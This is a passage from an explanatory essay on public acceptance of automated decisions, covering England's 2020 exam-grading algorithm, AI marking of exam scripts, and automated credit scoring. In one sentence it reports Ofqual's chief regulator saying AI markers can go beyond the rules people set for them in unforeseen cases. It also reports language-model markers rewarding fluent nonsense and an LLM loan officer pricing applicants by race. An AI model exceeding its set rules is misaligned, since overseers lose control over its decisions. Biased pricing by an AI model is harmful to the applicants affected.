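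In a class this large, the model used the teachers' ranking of students but not the grades they had chosen. It treated small classes differently because a few past results are weak evidence of how the next group will do. If a school had entered about five students or fewer for a subject, they received their teachers' grades. For between five and 15 students, the model combined the teachers' grades with its prediction from past results. Since teachers' grades were generally higher, this helped students in small classes, which are more common in private schools.

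On 13 August 2020, students learned that the process had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' A-level grades in England, 35.6 per cent by one grade and 3.5 per cent by two or three. Raconteur's *Questioning the role of AI in exam marking* gives the figure as more than 40 per cent of students. The official figure counts grades, and most students take three subjects, so the share of students who had at least one grade lowered could easily be higher.

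Students protested outside the Department for Education in London, and some chanted against the algorithm. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and let students receive their teachers' grade, or the model's if that was higher.

Some of the lowering was defensible. Once teachers' grades were allowed to stand, more than a third of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about a quarter in 2019. But a model can get the national total right and still give individual students the wrong grade. The model could not detect whether Leah was the best fifth-placed student her school had ever had, and she may have been.

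A poll commissioned soon afterwards by BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain, found that 53 per cent of UK adults had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them, and only 7 per cent trusted the education sector to do so. Without a matching poll from before the summer, these figures cannot show how much of the distrust came from the exam results. The question also covered every kind of algorithm, not only those used to set grades.

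Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although Raconteur points out that the model used statistical methods, not AI. The affair still interrupted research on AI marking. In January 2020 Ofqual had invited schools to send in essays for a study, which went on hold after the summer.

### Which objections apply to marking

Much of the anger in 2020 was about prediction and would not apply to software that marks a script.

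| Objection | Predicted grade | Automated mark |
|---|---|---|
| My school's past results held me back | Applies directly | Does not apply directly, though a marking model may be biased against some groups |
| I had no chance to show what I could do | Applies, because there was no exam | Does not apply |
| The system missed what was good in my essay | Does not apply, because there was no essay | Applies if the software rewards the wrong things |
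| No examiner read my work | Applies, though a teacher had ranked me | Applies |
| I cannot find out what decided my result | Ofqual published the method, but it was hard to follow | Depends on the type of software |

The 2020 grades were arguably not fully automated, because teachers who knew the students had ranked them within their class. That human involvement did little to make the results acceptable. Leah's teachers thought she deserved an A, but the process used their opinion only to decide which of the available grades she got.

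The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that people would reject automated marking. A student who was furious that her school's history had decided her grade might prefer a program that marked her own exam, or might find that no better. We cannot tell from the protests, because nobody offered students that choice.

### How software marks a script

The difficulty of automated marking depends on the question. If the only correct answer is "oxygen", software can check each answer against a list that includes acceptable misspellings. Experts make most of the judgements in advance, when they write the question and the list. An essay is much harder to mark automatically because the mark scheme describes several levels of performance, and the examiner has to decide which description fits best and then choose a mark within that level.

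Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, sets out five types of automated marking.

| Type | How it produces a mark | Same answer always gets the same mark? | Can experts see how it reached the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Applies rules that experts wrote | Yes | Yes |
| Feature-based model | Measures features that its designers chose, such as range of vocabulary, and weighs them to match human marks | Yes | Yes |
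| Neural network trained on marked answers | Finds its own patterns in human-marked answers | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned language model | Starts from a general language model and trains it further on marked answers | Not necessarily | No |
| General-purpose language model | Receives the mark scheme and the answer, sometimes with a few examples | Not necessarily | No |

The general-purpose model is attractive because a board would not have to build a new system for every question. England's exam boards write new papers each year and rarely try out the questions beforehand, so they have no marked answers to train on. But Williamson cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which essay-marking systems built for one question still tended to do better than general ones.

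Older research on essay marking may not apply well to A levels. Most of it scored the quality of writing in pieces of about 300 words, often from tests of English as an additional language, whereas a history examiner mainly judges whether the argument is sound.

Most students in England still write their exams by hand, so software has to turn their handwriting into text before marking it. Recognition software based on a language model may replace an unusual word with a common one or correct a spelling mistake, so a student could gain or lose marks for something she did not write.

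### How closely software and examiners agree

Researchers usually test a marking system by comparing its marks with an examiner's. The simplest measure, how often the two marks are identical, can mislead. If an examiner gives 60 out of 100 essays three marks out of five, a program that gives every essay three marks without analysing any of them will agree with the examiner 60 per cent of the time.

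A common alternative, quadratic weighted kappa, corrects for this and treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks) ÷ (average squared gap if the same marks were paired at random)

Suppose an examiner gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a program gives them 1, 2, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.25. Pairing each of the examiner's marks with each of the program's gives an average squared difference of 3, so κ is 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92. Perfect agreement would give a κ of 1, while a program that gave every essay a 3 would score 0.

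Examiners also disagree with one another, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard for many subjects. In 2018 Ofqual estimated the chance that a student would receive the grade a senior examiner's marking would have produced. It was about 96 per cent in mathematics but only 52 per cent in combined English language and literature. A program that was only as consistent as human examiners would therefore give a different grade from the senior examiner's to about 4 per cent of students in mathematics and almost half in the combined English subject.

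The studies Williamson reviews reach mixed conclusions about language models as markers. Henkel and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could match expert human markers on short answers without any special training, but recommended it only for low-stakes tests. Johnson and Zhang (2024) gave essays to GPT-4o with no marked examples and found that it predicted the writer's ethnicity better than the essay's score. Tate and colleagues advised against using AI in high-stakes exams.

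Newer models have since overtaken the ones these studies tested, so the studies are weak evidence of what software could do in the next exam season. Language models have improved in general, but only a trial on A-level history papers would show how well they mark them. Williamson deliberately left out any comparison of how accurate particular systems are, so that paper can't provide this evidence either.

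A program that agrees well with examiners may still have faults. Examiners' individual idiosyncrasies partly cancel out across thousands of scripts, but a program may differ from examiners in the same direction every time. If it penalised spelling more heavily, for example, students who struggle with spelling would lose marks on every paper. Some systems based on language models have also given undeservedly high scores to essays with shuffled words or fluent nonsense. Few honest candidates write like that, so a test on ordinary scripts might not reveal the fault. It would matter more once students knew that software was marking them and teachers began to coach them for it.

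### Automated scoring in Texas

Texas has used a scoring engine to mark most written answers in STAAR, the state's tests for school pupils, since the 2023–24 school year. The Texas Education Agency trained the engine on answers that people had marked. The agency sends about a quarter of new answers to human scorers, including those the engine scores with low confidence. It expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year, mostly by hiring fewer temporary scorers.

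School leaders complained that they heard about the change late, and some reported a sharp rise in answers that scored zero. The agency denied that the engine was responsible. The Dallas school district later asked for several thousand answers to be rescored, and by its count more than two fifths received higher marks. The district presumably chose answers whose marks it doubted, so that proportion would not apply across the state. Rescoring would also have changed some marks if people had done the original scoring.

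Parents can ask to have a person rescore the exam for $50, a fee the state waives if the score goes up. Families that cannot risk $50 are less likely to ask.

According to Williamson, automated essay scoring is also well established in the GRE, an American test for entry to postgraduate study, and in TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Both repeatedly test much the same skill in similar groups of people, so the cost of checking the software is spread over many sittings. The long use of automated scoring in these tests shows that institutions and candidates will tolerate it. Candidates may not approve of it, though, since anyone who needs a GRE score has to accept how the test is marked.

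### What students, parents and teachers think

Evidence on acceptance in England is old or indirect. In an earlier YouGov survey for Ofqual, 26 per cent of respondents were happy with AI marking, and teachers were more opposed than others. The technology and people's experience of it have changed so much since then that the survey is no longer a good measure of current opinion.

The latest survey in Ofqual's regular series, *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026), does not update that figure. YouGov surveyed students, parents, teachers, employers and others in November and December 2025. The report has sections on confidence in marking, appeals and on-screen exams, but none on AI marking.

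More survey respondents than in the previous wave agreed that examiners mark GCSEs and A levels accurately, so there is no sign that public confidence in human marking is falling. Fewer, only about half, agreed that the process for reviews and appeals is fair. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether on-screen exams would be fairer than pen and paper, with 33 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing.

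The UK government found an aversion to AI marking homework, and this may well extend to exams. A better study would tell students and parents how often examiners disagree, describe a program with a known error rate, and ask whether they would choose the examiners or the program. It would also need to ask about the right to a human review.

Teachers may object even to assistance from AI. *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, a second-hand account from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that guidance from the exam boards' joint council lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework, as long as AI is never the sole or primary marker. A director of innovation at a London school called the policy preposterous, partly because teachers had no training in marking with these tools. Under the policy, a human still decides, with advice from AI. Swiss respondents preferred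 this arrangement to every alternative for other kinds of decision.

### Ofqual's reasons for requiring a human marker

Ofqual first told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the only marker would break its rules, as Tes' *Exams* (2024) reports. Ofqual's January 2026 blog post, *Using AI in marking*, repeats the rule and calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its AI policy in July 2026, but its notice, carried in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, states that its regulatory approach is the same.

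The ban rests partly on a definition. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements about a student's attainment. Even a perfect marking program would break that rule, because it would not be a person. Without support from the other reasons for the ban, the rule is only a matter of wording.

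One objection to AI marking is that AI does not understand what it marks. Williamson treats academic judgement as thinking about another person's thinking, and argues that current systems cannot do this. Researchers still disagree about what language models understand, and the question may become harder to settle as newer models write better comments on essays. The working paper also accepts that established methods for validating marks do not require software to understand an answer or to mark as a human does. These methods are used to check whether marks reflect the skills the exam is supposed to test. On that view, a lack of understanding matters when it makes marks less valid, but someone who thinks a student deserves a reader who understands the work will not be satisfied by valid marks alone.

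Inaccuracy is the objection to AI marking that better models could most easily remove. In July 2026, Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, still thought AI was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking, according to the text of a speech quoted in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026). He said it makes mistakes, reflects biases and can go beyond the rules people set for it when it meets a case they did not foresee.

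Some of the inaccuracy arises because a language model may give the same essay different marks on different occasions, and because its supplier may change the model without warning. An exam board could reduce both problems by fixing the version it uses and averaging several marks for each script. Proving that the system works on this year's questions would be harder. Some researchers want to check it against a fresh sample of human marks for every exam, but they concede that this would remove much of the saving.

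Bias is harder to excuse than random error, even when students lose the same number of marks to each. Paul Newton, an assessment researcher whom Williamson cites, argues that the public tolerates unreliable marking more readily than biased marking because exams exist to replace favouritism. A harsh examiner may mark a few hundred scripts, and which students get him is a matter of chance. If a national marking model marks down one dialect, every student who writes in that dialect loses marks. But an exam board can test a model on thousands of scripts for such a bias and then correct it everywhere, which it cannot do with its examiners. Newer models might be less biased, but a board could confirm this only by testing them on work by the students concerned.

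Ofqual also objects that boards could not reliably explain AI marks. A language model can write a fluent justification for a mark, but it may not describe how the model produced that mark. Ofqual's rules require markers to consider everything in an answer that counts as evidence. With an opaque model, a board would struggle to show that the mark took account of the whole essay and not only the first half.

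Some philosophers reply that this standard is unfair to machines, because nobody can look inside an examiner's head either. Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher cited in the working paper, rejects the comparison because examiners work within a system of training, shared standards and monitoring meant to catch individual failings. This is a good argument against replacing that system with an unmonitored program, but a weaker one against a board that puts its software through similar checks, as Texas does with some answers. More capable models are not necessarily easier to explain, so the objection about explanation may outlast the one about accuracy.

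The remaining reason concerns what students have been led to expect. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, describes an expectation that trained human examiners will mark national exams. Abandoning human marking in the middle of a course would repeat one of the faults of 2020, when the terms changed after students had done most of the work. A student who knew from the start of her course that software would mark one paper could not make the same complaint, though she could still object to the terms themselves.

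Replacing examiners could also have effects that a comparison of marks would not reveal. Many examiners are teachers who use what they learn from marking in their teaching, and they could lose that benefit. A model trained on one year's marks may also keep applying that year's standard for a good essay after the subject's standards have changed.

### How a student would challenge an AI's mark

A student in England who doubts her mark normally has to go through her school:

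1. The school can get a copy of the marked script from the exam board.
2. It can ask for a review of marking. A second examiner looks at the script and the original marks, and corrects any error.
3. If the school still disagrees, it can appeal to the board.
4. After that, it can ask Ofqual to examine whether the board followed the proper procedures.

The board charges for a review but refunds the fee if the grade changes. A mark can go down as well as up.

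The second examiner changes the first mark only if no examiner could reasonably have given it. If Amina gets 22 out of 40 for a history essay and the reviewer would have given 25, she keeps 22 as long as it was a reasonable mark. The rule stops students from gaining an advantage just by asking for a second opinion, and is based on the assumption that the first examiner made a judgement worth respecting.

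If software had given the 22, the reviewer might have no academic judgement to respect, because according to Ofqual the program made none. She could mark the essay afresh and give it 25, but then students with the money and confidence to ask for a review would get a human examiner, while everyone else kept the program's mark. If she instead let any defensible mark stand, no person would have decided what Amina's essay was worth.

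A successful challenge could also lead to other scripts being re-marked. When a human examiner misses a page, the board corrects that script and perhaps checks the rest of the examiner's work. If Amina shows that the model marks down essays that begin with a counter-argument, the board has reason to re-examine every essay that begins that way, with only a few weeks before university places are settled. It would need enough trained examiners to do this, but automation would have given the board a reason to employ fewer.

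Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI were the primary marker, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Ofqual thinks much more work is needed on what a right of review would mean for AI marks.

The missing explanation may matter less here than Ofqual suggests. Amina's reviewer can compare the script with the mark scheme without knowing what the first examiner was thinking, and she could check a program's mark the same way. It is harder to decide how far to defer to that mark and what to do about everyone else who received one like it.

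### Is public confidence the only obstacle?

Exam boards sometimes suggest that AI marking is ready to use but lacks public support. Colin Hughes, then chief executive of the exam board AQA, told a schools conference that AI could start checking human markers "pretty much tomorrow morning" and that public confidence was "the only issue". Booth reported the remark in *Only public confidence stopping us from using AI in marking, says AQA*, when Jo Saxton, Bauckham's predecessor, ran Ofqual. Hughes compared AI marking to driverless cars, which in his view people reject even though they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

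Hughes was talking about AI that checks examiners, which Ofqual supports. If the software flags a strange mark, a person can look at the script again, and a false alarm wastes only time. His remark does not show that AQA thought AI could replace examiners. AQA's head of research had already argued that AI could not be a good marker even when its marks were accurate, an argument he refers to in *AI and exam marking* (Aloisi, 2023).

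The industry's more recent position is more cautious. The e-Assessment Association, which promotes technology in assessment, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that the task now is to build evidence and governance as well as confidence. Confidence depends partly on the other two. Parents have good reason to doubt a marking program that nobody has tested on their child's exam, and a publicity campaign would not supply the missing evidence.

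Hughes's comparison is partly right, however. People may hold software to a higher standard than examiners because they do not know how often examiners disagree. If a trial showed that a program matched the senior examiner's grade in English more often than human markers did, without disadvantaging any group of students, then keeping human marking would mean accepting more wrong grades in order to have a human reader. Some students, but not all, would choose that over a more accurate mark.

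Ofqual (2026) announced a consultation on new GCSEs on 30 November 2026. The announcement does not mention AI marking, but it proposes a compulsory on-screen test of practical skills for a new computing GCSE, which schools would teach from September 2029. On-screen exams would make automated marking easier because there would be no handwriting to convert, even if boards introduce them for other reasons.

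## Lending: automated credit decisions and how applicants judge them

Lenders have scored applicants by computer for decades, with far less protest than followed Robodebt or the 2020 exam grades. Even so, most people rate a bank employee above an AI when researchers ask about both, although who decided seems to matter much less when the loan is refused.

### How a lender turns an application into a decision

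A typical automated credit decision works as follows:

1. The lender combines the application form with a file from a credit reference agency, a company that records how people have borrowed and repaid.
2. A model turns these data into a score, which corresponds to the chance that the applicant will default.
3. The lender approves applicants who are well above a cut-off and refuses those below it.
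4. Applications in a band near the cut-off go to an underwriter, an employee who can ask for more documents before deciding.

The cut-off score is a commercial choice. If a lender earns £500 on each loan that is repaid and loses £9,500 on each default, it breaks even when 5 per cent of borrowers default, because 95 × £500 equals 5 × £9,500. A lender that charges more interest can take more risk, so one lender may accept an applicant whom another refuses on the same score.

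The simplest kind of model is a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about the applicant. Statisticians set the points using records of past loans. Suppose the bank that turned down the self-employed plumber uses this invented one:

| Fact | His record | His points | Average for approved borrowers | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current work | 2 years | 95 | 120 | 125 |
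| Share of card limit in use | 82% | 90 | 128 | 150 |
| Missed payments in the past year | One | 105 | 148 | 150 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 9 years | 136 | 128 | 140 |
| Loan compared with yearly income | 30% | 145 | 142 | 155 |
| Total | | 571 | 666 | 720 |

At 600 points, 19 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and each extra 40 points doubles that ratio. If r is the number who repay for each default, then:

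score = 600 + 40 × log₂(r ÷ 19)

The plumber's 571 points give an r of about 11.5, so roughly 8 in 100 borrowers like him default. The bank approves applicants with 640 points or more, sends those with 600 to 639 to an underwriter, and refuses the rest. His score was 29 points too low for an underwriter to review his application.

### Where the reasons for a refusal come from

A bank that uses a scorecard can find the main reasons for its decision by subtracting the applicant's points on each item from the maximum. The plumber lost 60 points for using so much of his card limit, 45 for the missed payment and 30 for his short time in his current work. The bank's letter could list the reasons in that order.

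The order of the reasons depends on the comparison, however. Compared with the average approved borrower, he lost 43 points for the missed payment, 38 for the card and 25 for his time in work, so the missed payment comes first. Both lists are accurate, but they would give him different ideas of what went wrong, and neither includes advice on what to do next. Although he cannot undo the missed payment, he can pay down his card. If using less than half the limit earned 120 points, he would reach 601 and an underwriter would look at his case.

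Subtraction works because each fact earns the same points whatever else is on the form. In a complex machine-learning model, the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Suppose such a model puts an applicant's risk at 8 per cent if he has both an irregular income and a heavily used card, but at 3 per cent if he has only one or neither. If he has both and is refused, taking away either one would remove the whole increase of five percentage points, so subtraction would attribute the refusal entirely to each.

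The Shapley value is a common way to divide a score among the facts behind it. It adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If the irregular income comes first, it adds nothing and the card then adds five points. If the card comes first, it adds nothing and the income adds all five, so each gets an average of 2.5 points. If the bank reports these as two equal reasons, the applicant won't learn that fixing either one is enough. Real models may use hundreds of facts, many of which overlap, so even a correct calculation can be hard to turn into a useful explanation.

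More explanation does not necessarily help applicants spot a bad decision either. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this on 8,860 UK adults from an online panel. The researchers built a simple model from real credit files and invented five applications. The model had decided two correctly and wrongly refused three. Participants imagined being the applicant, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

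All participants received some explanation. One group saw all the data available to the model, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. Another group saw only the data the model had used, the importance of each item and the exact rule that produced the decision.

| Reason the refusal was wrong | Challenged it after seeing all the data | Challenged it after seeing the rule |
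|---|---|---|
| The model had a false record of a debt collection | 92% | 92% |
| The model relied on one old debt and ignored an income of £180,000 | 77% | 59% |
| The model left out an income of £280,000 | 51% | 31% |

Seeing the rule made people worse at noticing that it was bad. People who saw it were also four percentage points more likely than the other group to feel confident about challenging a decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people given a rule may check whether the model followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense. The extra detail may also have made mistakes harder to find.

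Real applicants would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because the participants knew that the model could make errors and had a financial incentive to look for them. Still, the pattern makes sense for the plumber. If the bank had wrongly recorded a payment as missed, he could prove that he had made it. He would find it much harder to show that the scorecard gives too much weight to a single missed payment.

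### How many credit decisions involve no human

Official British figures count uses of AI rather than loans. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17 per cent of uses. According to The Stack, a technology news site, 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent involved fully autonomous decisions. Firms judged the impact of most uses to be small.

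The one-in-50 figure is a share of AI uses, so it does not measure the share of loans decided without a human. A bank that decides a million card applications a year with one model adds one use to the count, as does a bank whose lawyers summarise contracts with a chatbot. Firms may also leave out a traditional scorecard because they do not think of it as AI, even if they use it to refuse thousands of people a week. The share of credit decisions made without a human could therefore be far higher than 2 per cent. The figure for foundation models also does not show that lenders use them to approve or refuse applicants.

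Lenders sometimes increase human involvement in credit decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. In the second half of 2023, the company began to replace decisions made by AI alone with decisions that combine AI and human judgement. The AI still collects information about the borrower and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long.

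### Employees, AI and mortgage rates

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked each of 777 Americans from an online panel about one of four kinds of decision. The 197 people in the mortgage group read about a bank that charges more interest to clients who are more likely to default. They imagined being a client and rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to assess that risk, and then for an AI to do it "instead of employees".

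| Decision | Employee acceptable | AI acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Hiring a software engineer | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

For mortgages, the preference for the employee over the AI was large. The researchers report a rank-biserial correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no overall preference and 1 means that everyone who rated the two differently favoured the employee. The calculation excludes people who gave both the same rating and gives more weight to bigger differences. About 80 per cent of the weight was on the employee's side and 20 per cent on the AI's.

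People found AI about equally acceptable for mortgages, hiring and insurance. Their preference for a human varied because they thought well of bank employees and recruiters but had a much lower opinion of insurance staff who assess people. The mortgage result may therefore reflect the reputation of bank staff as much as views of AI.

An insurance company had built the AI in the mortgage story using data on past applicants from minority groups, and participants may have objected to either fact. Everyone rated the employee first, so they may have judged the AI against the employee. The risk assessment determined the price of a mortgage, not whether the client got one, so the 46 per cent who accepted the AI cannot be compared directly with the Rutgers figure of fewer than one in ten for final decisions on loans.

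Bosri and colleagues asked every participant to describe situations in which each decision-maker would be helpful and harmful, so the replies show a range of reasons but not how common each one is. Participants said employees could use judgement in "grey areas", such as applications from young adults, immigrants and gig workers who have not had time to build a credit history. They also said an employee might see that someone with a bad record is now in a better position. The drawbacks they mentioned were employees' prejudice, pressure to meet quotas and mood that day.

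They valued AI because it processes large numbers of applications quickly and consistently and has no emotions. They worried that it would learn past discrimination from its data, that nobody would notice wrong information, and that clients could not find out why their interest rate was high. One raised an objection that better software would not resolve, writing that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision".

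### Reactions to approval and refusal

Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, found that bank customers generally preferred human loan officers and thought them more humane and trustworthy. Customers accepted the algorithm more readily when they could understand how it decided. The study compared two ways of deciding, and people's preferences before a decision do not necessarily predict how they feel after receiving their own result.

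*Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, compared reactions to approvals and refusals in ten studies. According to Rotterdam School of Management, where two of the researchers worked, the studies randomly assigned participants to a human or an algorithmic decision-maker in situations such as loan and membership applications. Successful applicants were less pleased when an algorithm had approved them than when a person had. The difference was smaller after a refusal, and Penn Today describes customers as equally unhappy with both. Managers had predicted a different pattern.

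*Thumbs Up of Down*, an earlier draft of the paper, attributes this pattern to how people explain success and failure. Applicants find approval more flattering when it comes from a person than from an algorithm, because they can more easily take it as a sign of their own merit. When they are refused, they can easily blame something else, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) in FinTech decisions* (2023) describes two experiments with 503 users of financial technology, in which people refused a personal loan were more satisfied if an AI had refused them than if a credit analyst had. The paper attributes this to how well each decision-maker fitted the role people expected it to play. The reaction varied with the type of credit and with how sensitive a person was to rejection, so not every borrower may prefer to be refused by an AI.

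In the studies by Yalcin and colleagues, having a human decide made more difference to people who got what they wanted than to people who didn't. This suggests that people don't dislike automation only because they picture it turning them down. It also means that letting software approve applications while a person handles every refusal would put people where they add least to customers' satisfaction. There is still a good case for that compromise, because wrongly refused applicants need someone to find the mistake, which matters more than whether successful applicants feel flattered.

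### Why lending attracts less protest

Lending may have escaped protest partly because the automation is hard to see. People may be used to lenders refusing them, but most people in the UK had not heard of AI being used to assess loan repayment risk. FCA consumer research found that 16 per cent used AI for their own finances, mostly to summarise, explain or compare information rather than to hand over decisions. Another common explanation is that people are used to credit scores, but Swiss acceptance of automated loan decisions fell between 2022 and 2023, when growing familiarity should have raised it.

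A refused borrower can also go elsewhere, which a benefit claimant or an exam candidate usually cannot. *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World* (Günsberg and Kuhnen, 2026) studies online loan marketplaces, where borrowers can easily look for another lender. But another lender helps only if it would judge the applicant differently. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three would refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same records and similar models, all three could refuse as many as one in ten.

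The ratings collected by Bosri and colleagues partly fit this explanation. AI was significantly more acceptable for mortgages than for prison sentences, and defendants, unlike mortgage applicants, cannot go elsewhere. But a prison sentence also has much worse consequences than a mortgage rate, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a choice.

People may expect less of a private lender than of the state, since nobody is entitled to a loan, and this may explain why a refusal rarely becomes a political scandal. But people still care how companies decide. Participants preferred a human for hiring, which is also a private matter, about as strongly as for mortgages.

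An experiment with real money supports this. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Perceptions of fairness of algorithmic decision making* (2020) describes a game in which two people acted as bankers and a third, the spectator, could punish unfairness by moving earnings from one banker to the other. One banker's bank approved loans by ordinary methods and the other's used an algorithm. In some versions, the algorithm used information that could hint at a person's sex or ethnicity, such as postcode or salary. The team reports that spectators moved, on average, twice as much money away from banks with that kind of algorithm. So people apply a standard of fairness to private lenders.

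One possible explanation is that a lender can check its predictions against repayments, but it can do this only for borrowers as a group, and only for those it accepts. If the bank expects 3 per cent of them to default and 6 per cent do, it knows the model is wrong. But it refuses everyone with a record like the plumber's, so those who would have repaid can never prove it. An examiner can re-mark an essay and an official can compare a claim with the law, so a credit decision is harder for the person refused to check than an exam mark or a benefits decision.

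Borrowers who disapprove of automated decisions may also stay quiet because loan refusals do not happen to everyone at once. Students across England received their grades on the same morning and could compare them. Robodebt sent thousands of notices a week, many with the same kind of mistake. A refused borrower learns the result alone, may be embarrassed about it, and usually loses something she hoped for instead of something she already had. This explanation is a conjecture.

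### Does removing the loan officer reduce discrimination?

The argument for removing the loan officer is that an officer may respond to an applicant's face or accent, even without meaning to. A scorecard that has only the financial facts gives applicants with the same facts the same score.

A loan examiner's prejudice is hard to detect because a difference in approval rates might come from a difference in risk. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) got around this in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, using records from a British lender that made expensive short-term loans. They reasoned that an unbiased examiner applies the same standard to everyone, so the applicants who only just get a loan should be equally profitable whichever group they belong to. If, for example, the last British-born applicants an examiner accepts bring in £20 each and the last immigrants bring in £60, the examiner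 must have been turning away immigrants who would have earned the lender more than some of the people the examiner accepted.

In the published version of *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) found that a lender's examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, the lender's preferred measure. They found no sign of bias by the short-run measure that the lender used to judge the examiners' work. The examiners may therefore have been doing what the lender rewarded, not acting on personal dislike. The researchers also concluded that a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit could have avoided the bias. This supports automation, provided the model is given that long-run target. A model trained to pursue the same short-run target as the examiners could easily reproduce their decisions, and the lender would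 then apply them to every applicant.

Treating applicants with the same facts alike can also leave a large gap between groups. If one group has less family wealth and so relies more heavily on credit cards, a scorecard that does not use ethnicity will still refuse more of its members. Some of those refusals may rest on accurate predictions, so whether they are unfair depends on what one thinks a lender owes to people whose disadvantage makes them riskier. Either way, removing the loan officer would not close the gap. Bosri and colleagues connect participants' fear that AI would repeat past discrimination with research on racial disparities in American mortgage lending. They also mention women who complained that a credit card's algorithm gave them lower limits than men with similar finances.

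Newer AI could bring back the officer's prejudices in another form. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports a simulation in which a language model played a mortgage officer and the prompt stated the race of both officer and applicant. When the model played a white officer and received explicit racial labels, it offered Black applicants an average rate of 4.83 per cent, 0.31 percentage points more than it offered white applicants. On a £200,000 mortgage, that adds about £620 in interest in the first year. With other versions of the prompt, the gap for the white officer was 0.21 or 0.02 points.

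No sensible lender would put an applicant's race in the prompt, so the simulation does not measure discrimination by real lenders. But a model whose prices change so much with the wording of its instructions is a poor replacement for a scorecard with fixed points. A lender would have to test the whole system, including the prompt, each time it changed any part of it.

Keeping a loan officer involved may sometimes make decisions fairer. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of just accepting them. The experiment compared two ways of using loan officers, so it does not show that either would make better decisions than a good model working alone.

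Applicants seem to notice that a machine may be less prejudiced than a person. In the British survey, far more people expected AI to discriminate less than bank staff than expected it to discriminate more. One mortgage participant in the American study wrote that the AI "is not racist". It is less clear how much this makes people more willing to accept AI. People from minority groups did not differ significantly from others in how acceptable they found AI for mortgages, although those with most to fear from a prejudiced officer might have been expected to welcome it.

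*Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports four studies with 3,121 participants. People judged algorithmic decisions to be less biased than human ones but trusted them less and found them less satisfying. The dissertation attributes this to "bias tolerance", meaning that people know humans are biased but value human emotion enough to overlook it. The studies were not specifically about lending, and the tolerance had limits in tasks where emotion seemed irrelevant, such as handling data. An unbiased machine may therefore appeal more to applicants who think of a loan as a calculation than to those who hope the bank will be understanding.

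People may also tolerate bias in the AI itself. Bosri and colleagues gave about half the mortgage group a choice between an AI that favours clients with brown hair but otherwise sets correct rates, and versions that show less favouritism but make more mistakes. Three quarters chose one of the two more accurate options, and 43 per cent accepted strong favouritism to avoid any other errors. Yet spectators in the British game, who gave up none of their own money, still punished bankers for an algorithm that might reveal sex or ethnicity. Hair colour has no comparable history of discrimination, and Bosri and colleagues deliberately wrote that the AI "favors" one group, not that it harms the others. Some participants thought that favouring a group was harmless, although in lending everyone outside it pays a higher rate than they otherwise would.

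## Whether a human reviewer supplies the accountability people want

A human reviewer here means an employee who must approve each automated decision before it takes effect. The reviewer gives people someone to name when a decision goes wrong, but accountability depends more on whether the institution explains the decision and corrects it. Promising human review seems to raise acceptance a little, though people care more about accuracy and cost. Reviewers can also make decisions worse by missing errors and reversing correct decisions.

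### Who can answer for a decision

The complaint that nobody is accountable for a fully automated decision runs as follows:

1. Somebody must be able to answer for a serious decision about a person.
2. Only someone who judged the case can answer for the decision.
3. In a fully automated decision, nobody judged the case.
4. So nobody can answer for it.

Premise 3 is true by definition, and few people would dispute premise 1, so the argument depends on whether someone can answer for a case they did not judge.

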